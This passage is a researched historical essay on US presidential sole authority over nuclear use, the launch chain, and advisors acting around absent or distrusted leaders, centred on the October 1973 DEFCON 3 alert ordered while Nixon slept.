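# When advisors act around an absent or distrusted leader on nuclear matters

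## Who can order nuclear use in the United States, and where advisors stand

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule usually called sole authority. The president's main advisors on this decision are the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the highest-ranking military officer) and the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in Omaha that runs the nuclear forces. They can inform, question and argue, but the president does not need their consent or anyone else's.

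Some advisors have gone beyond argument and acted around the president. In October 1973 a group of senior officials put US forces on worldwide alert without President Richard Nixon in the room. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. After the second call, Milley also reviewed launch procedures with his staff. When such conduct restrains the leader, it is an informal check, meaning a restraint on a leader's nuclear power that depends on advisors' choices and not on any law or written procedure. A newer question is whether AI systems working between the leader, the advisors and the forces would strengthen these checks or bypass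 them.

### Where sole authority comes from

The rule that only the president can order nuclear use is older than the missiles now used to justify it. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman forbade any further atomic bombing without his explicit permission. The historian Wellerstein (2016) argues in *The President and the Bomb* that the rule at first had little to do with speed. Civilians and generals were fighting over who controlled the bomb, and Truman held that only an elected civilian could decide to use it. The National Security Council put the principle in writing in 1948.

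The president's sole authority to order nuclear use rests largely on policy tradition, with legal support from the constitutional role of commander in chief, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The Defense Department reaffirmed that authority in a November 2024 report to Congress.

The people who built this system worried mainly about a general acting without the president, and much less about a president acting against the advice of every general. Wellerstein concludes that asking what checks restrain the president gets the logic backwards, since the system exists to make sure that the president can launch.

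### How an order travels

Long before any crisis, the president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are for. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, and planners at Strategic Command choose targets and build strike options. Lawyers review the options against the law of armed conflict, which requires military necessity, a distinction between military and civilian targets, and proportionality. The options go into the "black book", which stays near the president at all times. The president can also ask for a strike that isn't in the book. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, with a faster legal review, but Knight-Boyle reports that a crisis would leave no time to build a large one.

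What happens next depends on who starts the conversation. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified to the Senate on launch authority in 2017, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military.

In the first case, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once. The data go to Strategic Command, to the North American air defense command in Colorado and to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. Officers there bring increasingly senior people into a call until, if the threat looks real, the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably go straight to the president. This emergency conference becomes a decision conference, which is separate and more formal, once the president wants to discuss nuclear options.

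The official description of the decision conference comes from *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, a memorandum that Milley gave Congress in September 2021 to answer questions about his conduct. He wrote that the procedures require the conference "for authentication and to verify presidential orders". Its primary participants are the secretary of defense, the chairman, legal counsel "and others". It is meant to ensure that the president is fully informed and "to discuss legality and proportionality".

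Milley was careful about his own role. By law, the chairman is not in the chain of command, the line of people who can lawfully give and pass on military orders. Presidential directive does put him in the chain of communication, the line through which orders and advice travel. Under a plan that President Trump had signed, messages between the president or the defense secretary and the top field commanders go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed", so his place in that chain depends on the president whose orders pass through it.

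Fewer advisors may also join the conference than the official list suggests. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of the system, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that alerts over the previous decade often failed to reach key advisors in time. He added that sometimes none of them checked in, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Milley's memorandum lists the participants but gives no minimum number. Rehearsal has also been uneven. Milley's staff rehearsed the procedures daily, while no president took part in a drill of the missile attack conference until Jimmy Carter did in October 1977, according to the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024).

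After the briefing, the president chooses. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase that holds the strike options. (Knight-Boyle writes that it also holds communications equipment, but according to a caption to Blair's article, it does not.) The president must then authenticate the order, which means proving that it comes from the person entitled to give it. He does this in seconds by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit".

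The Pentagon command center then turns the decision into a coded message of about 150 characters, which reaches the crews directly in a minute or two. The message contains the strike plan, the time to launch, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews open a safe, compare the codes in the message with a sealed card and, if they match, launch. Blair estimated that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines need about 15 minutes to launch. Bombers need about eight hours to reach their targets, which leaves time to recall them, but nobody can recall a missile.

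The land-based force can also launch despite refusals. Five crews of two officers share each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused.

### The minutes available

A long-range missile fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the president wants to fire before the warheads land, detection, assessment, advice, decision and launch must all happen within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Blair estimated six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing as short as 30 seconds. Ground radars may not detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes after launch, so a president who decides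 before then would have to rely on satellite data alone.

Under that pressure, advisors may not restrain the president. Blair used the word "jamming" for the way the procedure pushes a president towards quick retaliation, and the advisors on the call are the ones who apply that pressure.

The deadline applies only to a launch under attack, however. The president can also wait, because US forces, especially the submarines, could survive a first strike and retaliate later. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Council on Foreign Relations) that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack. If the president wants to strike first, no incoming missile imposes a deadline, so advisors have as long as the president is willing to keep talking to them.

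### What the steps test

Most of the checks on a launch order concern identity. The command center checks the president's code, and the crews check the codes in the launch message. Blair pointed out that the Pentagon command center and its backups hold every code in that message, so a match proves only that the order came from a command center. The crews have to assume that a president authorized it.

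Before officers treat an attack warning as confirmed, they compare data from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and ground radar.

Lawyers have time to review the legality of strike options thoroughly at the planning stage, but they judge them in the abstract. Whether a strike is lawful when ordered depends on the circumstances at that time. That question can be raised only at the decision conference, where Milley's memorandum provides for a discussion but not a ruling. The crews cannot judge whether the strike is lawful because they know almost nothing about why it was ordered.

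No step tests whether an order is wise. The procedure treats a lawful order with the right code the same way whether the decision is good or terrible, so only conversation with the president could prevent a terrible one.

### Can anyone in the conference stop an order?

The president has formal authority to order nuclear use without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. There is disagreement about what would happen in practice.

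The generals who have run the system tend to be reassuring. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask what was going on, bring in other advisors and refuse the order if it was illegal. General John Hyten, who held the same command in 2017, said that he would respond to an illegal order by offering the president alternatives (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). Feaver told the Senate that the president needs many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process.

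Blair was unconvinced. He wrote that the defense secretary does not confirm the order "or otherwise bless it in any way". The Pentagon's launch message reaches the crews and senior commanders at the same time, so a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late. He also noted that the generals' promise to resist illegal orders did not cover disastrous ones. Wellerstein calls the idea that Strategic Command would disobey a clear order "wishful thinking". He recalls Major Harold Hering, whom the Air Force removed after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

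The two camps seem to have different situations in mind. Kehler's case is strongest when the president asks for a nuclear strike with no crisis under way, because everyone on the call has a reason to be puzzled and time to say so, while Blair's is strongest when a conference is already running and the president makes up his mind. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, is not very worried about a president who becomes irrational on an ordinary day, but he told Knight-Boyle that there is little protection against one who is "erratic in a war". That is probably the real gap. Advisors can do a lot before the president authenticates the order and very little afterwards. The Congressional Research Service takes a similar view of legal objections, which it thinks are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

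The chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no formal power to stop a president from using the nuclear codes, so claims that one has done so deserve suspicion. In April 2026 Larry Johnson, a former CIA analyst, claimed on a podcast that the chairman had stopped President Trump from using the codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reported that the White House called the claim false and that nobody had produced evidence for it.

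### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

No directive made public by the end of September 2026 had changed who gives a nuclear order or who checks it, but the procedure may still change. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said officials were re-examining the president's employment guidance, including the responsibilities of the Strategic Command chief and the defense secretary's authorities (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). Those are the posts that matter for an advisor's check, though Colby did not say what might change.

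Most of what officials have disclosed concerns the president's strike options. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Colby told the Senate in September that the Pentagon was increasing those options. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* explains that the law requires the executive branch to send Congress a summary 60 days before changes to the guidance take effect. But the detailed launch procedures are secret, according to Milley, and could change without the public knowing.

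The Pentagon is replacing many of the roughly 250 systems that carry warnings and orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the network's purpose is still to support the president's authority.

### Raising an alert is a different act

DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, is a scale for the alert level of US forces. It runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. The United States and Canada adopted it in 1959 after communication mix-ups during an air defense exercise.

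When the alert level changes, commanders must carry out plans they already have. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* describes how Blair, on duty in a Montana missile capsule in October 1973, and his partner made sure the blast doors were closed, opened their safes, and laid their code cards and launch keys on the console. The keys stayed there for the length of the alert. At a base in Guam, crews readied extra bombers with nuclear weapons on board. The crews would still have needed a valid launch order to fire.

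An alert can also be undone, and more people can order one. The White House and the Joint Chiefs can raise the alert level for the whole world, for a region or for one branch of the forces, and commanders have raised it for their own units. None of them needs the president's code card to do so. An alert is therefore probably the most serious nuclear step an advisor could take without the president.

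Raising the alert level carries risks. An alert removes some of the delay between an order and a launch, and the other side has to guess what it means. It can also have unintended effects. On September 11, 2001, according to Blair, officials went to DEFCON 3 because it was the quickest way to secure military bases. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, although the hijackers had no nuclear forces. Only four worldwide alerts are publicly known, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001. None went beyond DEFCON 3, but the command in charge of bombers and missiles at the time reached DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis.

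### Lawful routes when a president is absent or unfit

If the president dies, resigns or is removed through impeachment, the vice president becomes president and takes over the full, sole authority to order nuclear use. Next in line are the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. The law is clear about this order, but Brent Scowcroft, formerly President Ford's national security adviser, observed in 1981 that most of these people knew almost nothing about nuclear command.

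The Twenty-fifth Amendment, in force since 1967, covers a president who is alive but unable to serve. A president can hand over power temporarily by letter. Under the amendment's fourth section, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice president becomes acting president at once. If the president objects, the vice president and cabinet have four days to repeat their declaration. Congress then has up to 21 days to decide the matter, and only a two-thirds vote of both houses keeps the president out of power.

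Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment is the closest thing to a legal remedy for an unfit president, but it is poorly suited to a nuclear crisis. Gathering a cabinet majority takes at least hours, while a launch decision takes minutes. The process also requires a vice president, so it was unavailable on the night of the October 1973 alert. Spiro Agnew had resigned on October 10, and Gerald Ford did not take office until December. Because the amendment works by replacing the leader, it doesn't help officials who want to keep a president in office but screen his orders.

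A short absence can pass without any formal transfer of the president's powers, as on the day Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981. He was separated from the aide with the football, and hospital staff threw out his clothes with the code card in them. The FBI later found the card in a hospital trash can.

A president can prepare for absence by delegating authority in advance. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, and in 1959 he approved instructions that allowed certain commanders to answer a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try. John Kennedy left this in place even though his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president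 died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut this back after the advisors he consulted unanimously recommended it.

According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal delegation, to the North American air defense commander, ended in 1992. Kehler explains that officials gradually saw that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The record is thin, though, because these arrangements are among the government's most secret. A State Department advisory board wrote in 2016 that there was no advance delegation, but added that arrangements for when leaders cannot be reached "might be an exception".

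### Three kinds of informal action

Delegation, succession and the Twenty-fifth Amendment all transfer authority through a recognized act. The advisors of 1973, 1974 and 2020–21 used none of them, and what they did was different in kind from such a transfer.

Advisors act in the leader's place when they make a decision that belongs to the leader without the leader's involvement. They issue the order themselves, so there is no presidential order to question or slow down. This can restrain a leader, but it can just as well commit the leader to a course of action.

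Rerouting is an instruction to send the leader's orders to an advisor, or confirm them with that advisor, before carrying them out, even though the advisor has no legal veto. It turns someone whose job is to relay orders or give advice into a gatekeeper. Unlike an advisor's argument in the decision conference, rerouting depends on subordinates following a rule that nobody had the authority to make.

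An advisor who reminds subordinates what the procedure already requires, or reassures a foreign government that no attack is coming, leaves the rules unchanged. This is the easiest of these actions to defend, but a small change in wording can turn a reminder into rerouting. An advisor who tells subordinates to do nothing until the chairman joins the call, instead of reminding them that the chairman joins it, has created a new procedure.

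## Acting in the leader's place: the DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973

Late on October 24, 1973, a small group of unelected officials in the White House put US forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on alert while President Nixon was in the residence, apparently asleep. They wanted to stop the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. Unlike advisors in the later cases, who worried about what the president might do, they were not trying to restrain Nixon. They made a decision that belonged to him, and they chose to escalate by making the country readier for nuclear war.

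### The cease-fire that Kissinger loosened

Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6, hoping to recover land they lost in 1967. The Soviet Union flew arms to the Arab side, and the United States to Israel. By October 20 Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and were close to cutting off Egypt's Third Army, at least 20,000 men. Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, flew to Moscow and agreed on a cease-fire with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The UN Security Council adopted it early on October 22.

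Kissinger then gave Israel room to ignore the ceasefire. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, includes a cable in which Kissinger asked for the Israeli ambassador to be told that Washington would understand if Israel needed extra time. On a stop in Tel Aviv the next day, Kissinger told Prime Minister Golda Meir to expect no "violent protests from Washington" if Israeli forces moved while he was flying home. The Israelis kept attacking and finished encircling Egypt's Third Army. Kissinger later wrote of a "sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened them.

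Very few people knew about Kissinger's exchanges with the Israelis. In *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Quandt (2023) quotes an Israeli cable of October 23 that reports Kissinger saying he would lose his job if anyone knew how intimate the two sides were. Quandt, who was acting head of the Middle East office on the National Security Council staff at the time, infers that Nixon did not know what Kissinger was telling the Israelis and would not have approved.

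On October 23 Brezhnev sent two protests over the hotline to Washington, calling the Israeli attacks treachery and hinting that the United States was behind them.

### The night of October 24

The fullest reconstruction of the night is *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history by the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It draws on telephone transcripts, interviews with Schlesinger and the notes of Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

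At 7:05 p.m. the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, phoned Kissinger and said that Moscow would support a UN resolution sending Soviet and American troops to enforce the cease-fire. Kissinger answered that the United States would veto it, and then a call from Nixon interrupted them.

Nixon had phoned about Watergate, not the Middle East. Four days earlier he had forced out Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, after the attorney general and his deputy refused to fire Cox. Members of Congress were now calling for impeachment. Kissinger recalled that Nixon was "as agitated and emotional as I had ever heard him" that evening. Nixon said that his enemies wanted to kill him and that he might physically die. Kissinger urged him to fight on and did not mention what Dobrynin had just said.

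At 9:35 p.m., according to Kissinger's memoirs, Dobrynin phoned again and read out a letter from Brezhnev to Nixon. Historians have found no other record of the call, and a note on the written copy of the letter records its arrival at 10 p.m. Brezhnev proposed that the two powers send troops to Egypt together. If the United States would not, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

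Kissinger called Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, at 9:50 and asked whether he should wake the president. Haig said no. Kissinger later wrote that he took this to mean Haig thought Nixon was too distraught to take part, and that he was convinced Haig was right.

Haig and Kissinger spoke again at 10:20, and Haig asked whether Kissinger had talked to the president. Kissinger said he had not, because Nixon "would just start charging around" before they had analyzed the problem. Haig told him that Nixon "has to be a part of everything you are doing". When Kissinger asked a second time whether to wake Nixon, Haig did not answer and asked him to hold the meeting at the White House instead of the State Department. The OSD Historical Office thinks the location mattered because at the White House Kissinger would be acting as national security adviser, and so more plausibly under the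 authority of Nixon, who was asleep in the residence.

The meeting began in the Situation Room at about 10:40. Kissinger, Schlesinger and Moorer attended, along with CIA director William Colby and two Kissinger aides, his deputy Brent Scowcroft and his military assistant Jonathan Howe. Schlesinger remembered Haig coming and going. A member of Kissinger's staff later joked that the principals were "Kissinger, Kissinger, and Schlesinger".

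Moorer listed the signs that the Soviets might send troops. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on continuous alert. The Soviet airlift to Egypt had suddenly stopped, which could mean that the planes were preparing to carry troops. Heavy sea traffic might already have delivered the troops' weapons. He also warned that the Middle East was the worst place in the world to fight the Soviets, since the United States could not count on allied support and had only one usable airfield on the way, in the Azores. When Kissinger suggested telling the Israelis to hit the Third Army if Soviet troops landed, Moorer objected that this would give Moscow a justification for intervening. The measures the group later adopted did not include the idea.

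The officials also felt short of time. Dawn would break in Egypt within a few hours, and they thought that was the best time for the Soviets to land airborne troops, according to Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1973–1976*, the Joint Chiefs' official history.

At 11:41 p.m., on Schlesinger's direction, Moorer ordered US commands around the world to DEFCON 3. At 11:55 a message in Nixon's name went to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. According to the notes in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, Kissinger meant it to persuade Sadat to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops. At 1:03 a.m. Kissinger told the British ambassador about the alert. At 2 a.m. Schlesinger and his deputy, William Clements, met the Joint Chiefs at the Pentagon.

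The reply to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. on October 25. It bore Nixon's name, but Kissinger had presented the draft to the group. It said the United States could "in no event accept unilateral action" and warned of "incalculable consequences".

### What they alerted and moved

Taken together, the two official histories list these steps:

- DEFCON 3 for US commands worldwide, both conventional and nuclear.
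- The Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, readied a strike force of more than a thousand aircraft and raised the preparedness of its missile silos.
- Seventy-five B-52 bombers on Guam received orders to return.
- The carrier *John F. Kennedy* moved into the Mediterranean, and the *Franklin D. Roosevelt* left the waters off Sicily to join the *Independence* south of Crete.
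- An amphibious force at Crete put to sea.
- The 82nd Airborne Division in North Carolina and the US European Command went on alert.
- At the 2 a.m. meeting the Joint Chiefs sent another carrier towards Singapore, from where it could enter the Indian Ocean, and kept the 1st Infantry Division in Germany for an extra week after an exercise.

At the same meeting the chiefs discussed what it would take to go to DEFCON 2. The next day Schlesinger told reporters that the country had been "very far away from a confrontation".

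The group made some of these moves because it feared that Moscow might not notice the change in DEFCON soon enough. Yet Kissinger also hoped to keep the alert from the American public. That was never realistic, because air defense units were largely reservists, and their families were getting phone calls in the night. After three hours of sleep, Kissinger heard on the radio that the news was public. Officials continued to keep the alert secret even after secrecy had lost any purpose. Burr (2009) found the Air Force still deleting the alert from a history of the crisis, on the ground that disclosure would seriously damage national security.

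Later that morning, Haig told Nixon what had happened. Kissinger briefed Nixon in more detail at 8 a.m., and Nixon approved. By 8:40, when he and Kissinger were briefing members of Congress, the forces had been at DEFCON 3 for more than eight hours.

Kissinger and Schlesinger also decided when the alert should end. When Kissinger phoned that afternoon, Schlesinger asked whether to lower the level. Kissinger told him to wait until midnight, because lowering it right after a UN vote would make the alert look like a pressure tactic. Commands stood down over October 25 and 26, after the Security Council voted to send a peacekeeping force that excluded Soviet and American troops. Kissinger told Nixon that he had "won again."

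### What Nixon knew and when

At a press conference on October 26, Nixon said that he had ordered the alert "shortly after midnight on Thursday", but Moorer's order had gone out at 11:41 on Wednesday night. Nixon claimed less in his memoirs, where he wrote that when Haig told him about the letter, he said that Haig and Kissinger should meet to plan a firm reaction, "even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes this passage and credits Nixon with raising the alert on October 25.

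Haig's memoirs partly support him. Haig wrote that he told Nixon about the 10:20 conversation, and that Nixon waved a hand and said, "You know what I want, Al; you handle the meeting." Haig conceded that Nixon had not specifically ordered an alert, but maintained that everyone knew he wanted one.

On October 26, 1973, Schlesinger told reporters that the president had been "in complete command at all times" and that he believed Kissinger had just spoken with Nixon. In a 2007 interview, Schlesinger said that he had not talked to Nixon himself, but that Haig kept leaving the meeting and coming back to report whether the president had agreed to something.

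Kissinger's account is the plainest and the least flattering to the White House. Haig thought Nixon too distraught, Kissinger agreed, and they went ahead.

The OSD Historical Office gives two possible explanations for Schlesinger's later memory. Haig may have left the room from time to time as a ruse to convince everyone except Kissinger that the president was in command, or Schlesinger may have misremembered in a way that preserved the fiction of presidential direction. The chapter concludes that neither Kissinger nor Schlesinger sought Nixon's permission. Quandt and Burr also doubt that Nixon was directly involved.

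Another detail in the 2007 interview gives reason to distrust it. Schlesinger recalled his amazement when Moorer assured Kissinger that the alert could be discreet. But Poole, who worked from Moorer's papers, writes that Moorer told Kissinger the opposite, that recalling personnel would make the alert public at once. Moorer may have made his own part look better, but his notes date from the time, while Schlesinger was recalling the events 34 years later.

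The telephone transcripts favor Kissinger's version, at least up to 10:20, when he had not spoken to Nixon about the letter and Haig was still avoiding the question of whether to wake Nixon. They don't rule out that Haig spoke briefly with Nixon in the minutes before the meeting. Even if Haig's account is accurate, Nixon gave only general approval for a firm response, and others chose a worldwide nuclear alert and wrote to Brezhnev in his name.

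Every account in which Nixon took part that night depends on Haig, the only link between the Situation Room and the residence. The others in the room could not check what he told them, if he told them anything. An alert, unlike a launch, did not require the president's code, so one aide's word, or even a shared assumption about what the president would want, was enough to raise the readiness of the whole nuclear force.

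The judgment that Nixon was unfit to take part rested on evidence that was just as thin, Kissinger's emotional phone call with him and Haig's opinion. Robert Dallek has since asked whether Nixon was on sedatives, and Jussi Hanhimäki writes that he had been drinking and could not make informed decisions. That may be so, but nobody went to wake him and find out. He had been decisive enough ten days earlier, on October 14, when Kissinger hoped to end the military airlift to Israel. Nixon insisted on a bigger one, telling him, "It's got to be the works."

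A rested Nixon might not have read the letter as Kissinger did. In the same October 14 conversation, he said that the United States had been stringing the Russians along over the Middle East and that "Brezhnev and Nixon will settle this damn thing". A week later he instructed Kissinger, then in Moscow, to work for a settlement that the two superpowers would enforce together. Kissinger was shocked and did not follow the instruction, as Burr's 2003 collection documents. Brezhnev's letter was, on its face, an offer to enforce a cease-fire together. Nixon might well have refused it anyway, since a president facing impeachment had good reason to look tough, and he readily claimed the alert as his own afterwards. But Kissinger, who answered on his behalf, disagreed with him about how closely to work with Moscow.

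Nixon's advisors continued to act in his place after the crisis. Kissinger thought Nixon's press conference had humiliated Brezhnev, and he told Haig that the "crazy bastard really made a mess with the Russians". He asked Haig to phone Dobrynin in the president's name and explain that the president had not really meant what he said.

### Did the others agree, and who could call the meeting?

A 2018 opinion article in CounterPunch describes the alert as Kissinger's work alone. It claims that he was the only person in the room who expected Soviet intervention and that Schlesinger, Colby and Moorer opposed the alert. The article cites no document for this, and the official histories suggest otherwise for at least two of the three men.

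According to the OSD Historical Office, Moorer's notes record Schlesinger saying little, but together with Schlesinger's later recollections they suggest that he fully supported Kissinger's handling of the crisis. Schlesinger told interviewers that the alert was a way of telling Moscow that the government could still react. Moorer supplied most of the evidence that the Soviets were about to move. His recorded objections were to a ground war and to unleashing the Israelis, and he passed on the alert order without recorded protest. Colby's position is harder to determine because neither history reports anything he said at the meeting. Kissinger dominated the discussion, so silence from others is weak evidence that they independently agreed.

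The article also argues that under the National Security Act of 1947 only the president or vice president may chair a National Security Council meeting, unless the president authorizes someone else in writing, and that no such letter exists for that night. The vice presidency was vacant, so on this reading only Nixon could have convened the Council or authorized someone else to chair it.

Whether the rule applied depends on what kind of meeting this was, and the participants never settled that. The White House called it a meeting of the National Security Council. State Department records list it as a meeting of the Washington Special Actions Group, the Council's crisis committee, and Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that this label fitted better. Schlesinger spoke of an "abbreviated" Council. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, called it a "curious little rump NSC meeting".

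Kissinger's label resolves the problem about the chair, but it does not explain where a crisis committee got the power to make such a decision without the president. The alert order probably looked regular to those who received it, since it came from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the direction of the defense secretary, who is in the chain of command. Commanders had no reason to wonder whether Nixon was awake. The letter to Brezhnev is harder to defend. A defense secretary can order forces to a higher state of readiness, but no official has the right to warn another nuclear power in the president's name without his knowledge.

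### Why the letter looked like a threat

Kissinger regarded Brezhnev's letter as "one of the most serious challenges to an American President by a Soviet leader". He pointed to its bare salutation, "Mr. President", and its demand for an immediate and clear reply. The text, which the State Department published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), is milder than Kissinger's description. Brezhnev complained at length about Israel, proposed joint action as a good example of cooperation in the interest of peace, and wrote that he would "appreciate" a quick answer. He made the threat in one sentence, writing only that Moscow would have to "consider the question" of acting alone.

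Still, it was a threat, and the officials had other reasons to take it seriously. The airborne divisions, the missing transport planes and the ships were all consistent with a Soviet intervention. They also thought Nixon's political weakness made one plausible. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning president," Kissinger told Haig before the meeting. In the Situation Room he said that the Soviets now saw Nixon as "non-functional". Schlesinger also worried that Moscow thought Watergate had paralyzed Washington.

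A Soviet ship may have added to the alarm. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported on declassified CIA briefings for Nixon that the historian Timothy Naftali had reviewed. They show that American intelligence believed a Soviet ship bound for Egypt was carrying nuclear weapons, and that two Soviet amphibious ships were nearing Egypt. JTA presents this as the trigger for the alert, which is probably too strong, since neither official history mentions a nuclear cargo in its account of the meeting. Quandt recalls that a monitoring system at the Dardanelles, the strait between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, had picked up signs of nuclear weapons on passing ships. One of those ships later docked at Alexandria, and some officials wondered whether it carried warheads for the Scud missiles in Egypt. Schlesinger later said he was concerned but thought it unlikely. CounterPunch dismisses the readings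 because the system was erratic and often registered radiation wrongly.

The group did consider the explanation that now looks right, which is that the Soviets truly felt deceived by Israel's violations of the cease-fire. Kissinger listed it among the possible motives, but the others could not weigh it properly. Schlesinger did not know that Kissinger had told the Israelis they could run past the deadline. Apart from Kissinger, probably only Scowcroft, who had received the cable for the Israeli ambassador, knew much about it. To anyone unaware of this, Brezhnev's angry letter looked like a pretext rather than the protest of a man who thought he had been cheated. Several experienced people were in the room to check one another, but on the point that mattered most they all depended on Kissinger, who had a personal reason not to bring it up. This is a shared failure, in which several checks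 fail together because they rely on the same person or the same information.

### What Brezhnev intended

Soviet sources that became available after the Cold War show that the officials misread Moscow in almost every respect. Kissinger suspected that hard-liners had forced Brezhnev to send the letter, but several members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, drafted it, and Brezhnev himself added the line about acting alone. That threat was a bluff meant to push the Americans into enforcing the cease-fire jointly, and the Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene in the Middle East. Soviet leaders also barely understood Watergate, because they could not imagine how such a minor incident might threaten a president's hold on office, though the Americans had assumed that Moscow saw the disorder in Washington as clearly as they did.

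The alert surprised the Soviets, who detected it immediately. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues urged him to mobilize Soviet forces in response, but he refused. He wondered whether Nixon's troubles at home had strained his nerves, and said, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." As far as anyone can show, Nixon had not ordered the alert.

Brezhnev was not in the best condition either. Drawing on newly declassified Soviet documents, Radchenko (2018) reports in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* that Brezhnev had become addicted to sleeping pills, which clouded his thinking when he combined them with alcohol. Five days after the alert, Yuri Andropov, a senior colleague, wrote to warn him that the Americans and Sadat had conspired to overwork him. Radchenko thinks that Andropov and perhaps others quietly kept Brezhnev out of a war, and that luck helped.

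### Deterrence, or a bluff made worse

Kissinger told Schlesinger the next day that he thought the alert had worked. No Soviet troops landed, and the tone from Moscow softened within hours. In his reply of October 25, preserved in Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973), Brezhnev said he had sent 70 people to Cairo to observe the cease-fire and offered to work with American observers. Kissinger, plainly satisfied, told Dobrynin that he had hoped for such a reaction but had not been completely sure of it.

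The mild Soviet reply would make sense whether the alert had frightened Brezhnev off or he had never meant to send an army. Judging the alert's effect therefore depends on the evidence about Soviet plans, which suggests that there was little to deter. It is possible, as a defender of the alert could argue, that the Soviets would have improvised an intervention without a plan, using the seven airborne divisions they had on alert. But the only Soviet push for mobilization that the histories record came after the American alert and in response to it.

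Besides the alert, Washington was now ready that day to send observers of its own, as Brezhnev's reply mentions, and this gave him a face-saving way to back down. The United States then pressed Israel. On October 26 Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador that Israel would "lose everything" if it kept supplies from the Third Army, and the next day Israel agreed to let a convoy through. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had been the Navy's chief during the crisis, claimed in 1975 that the United States had backed down before a Soviet ultimatum and forced Israel to stop. Moorer thought that "way off the track", since Washington had its own reasons for sparing Egypt a humiliation. Even so, Brezhnev had wanted the Americans to restrain Israel, and within three days they were doing so.

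The alert probably raised the risk of war more than it lowered it. The officials could not have known that the letter was a bluff, and a precaution against seven alerted divisions was not foolish. But a worldwide nuclear alert went beyond precaution and made any later misunderstanding more dangerous. The next morning, with US nuclear forces at DEFCON 3, an intercepted Soviet message briefly alarmed officials in the Situation Room because it seemed to show that troops were on their way to Cairo. Kissinger called Dobrynin and learned that these were the cease-fire observers.

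America's NATO allies were also furious that nobody had warned them of the alert. Britain was the exception, but the documented call to its ambassador came more than an hour after the order had gone out. Quandt agrees with the scholars Galen Jackson and Marc Trachtenberg that the crisis helped to end any effective policy of détente, the easing of relations with Moscow, for the rest of Kissinger's time in power. He puts much of the blame on Kissinger for encouraging the Israelis, and argues that without that encouragement there would have been no DEFCON 3 drama.

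### The secret alert of 1969

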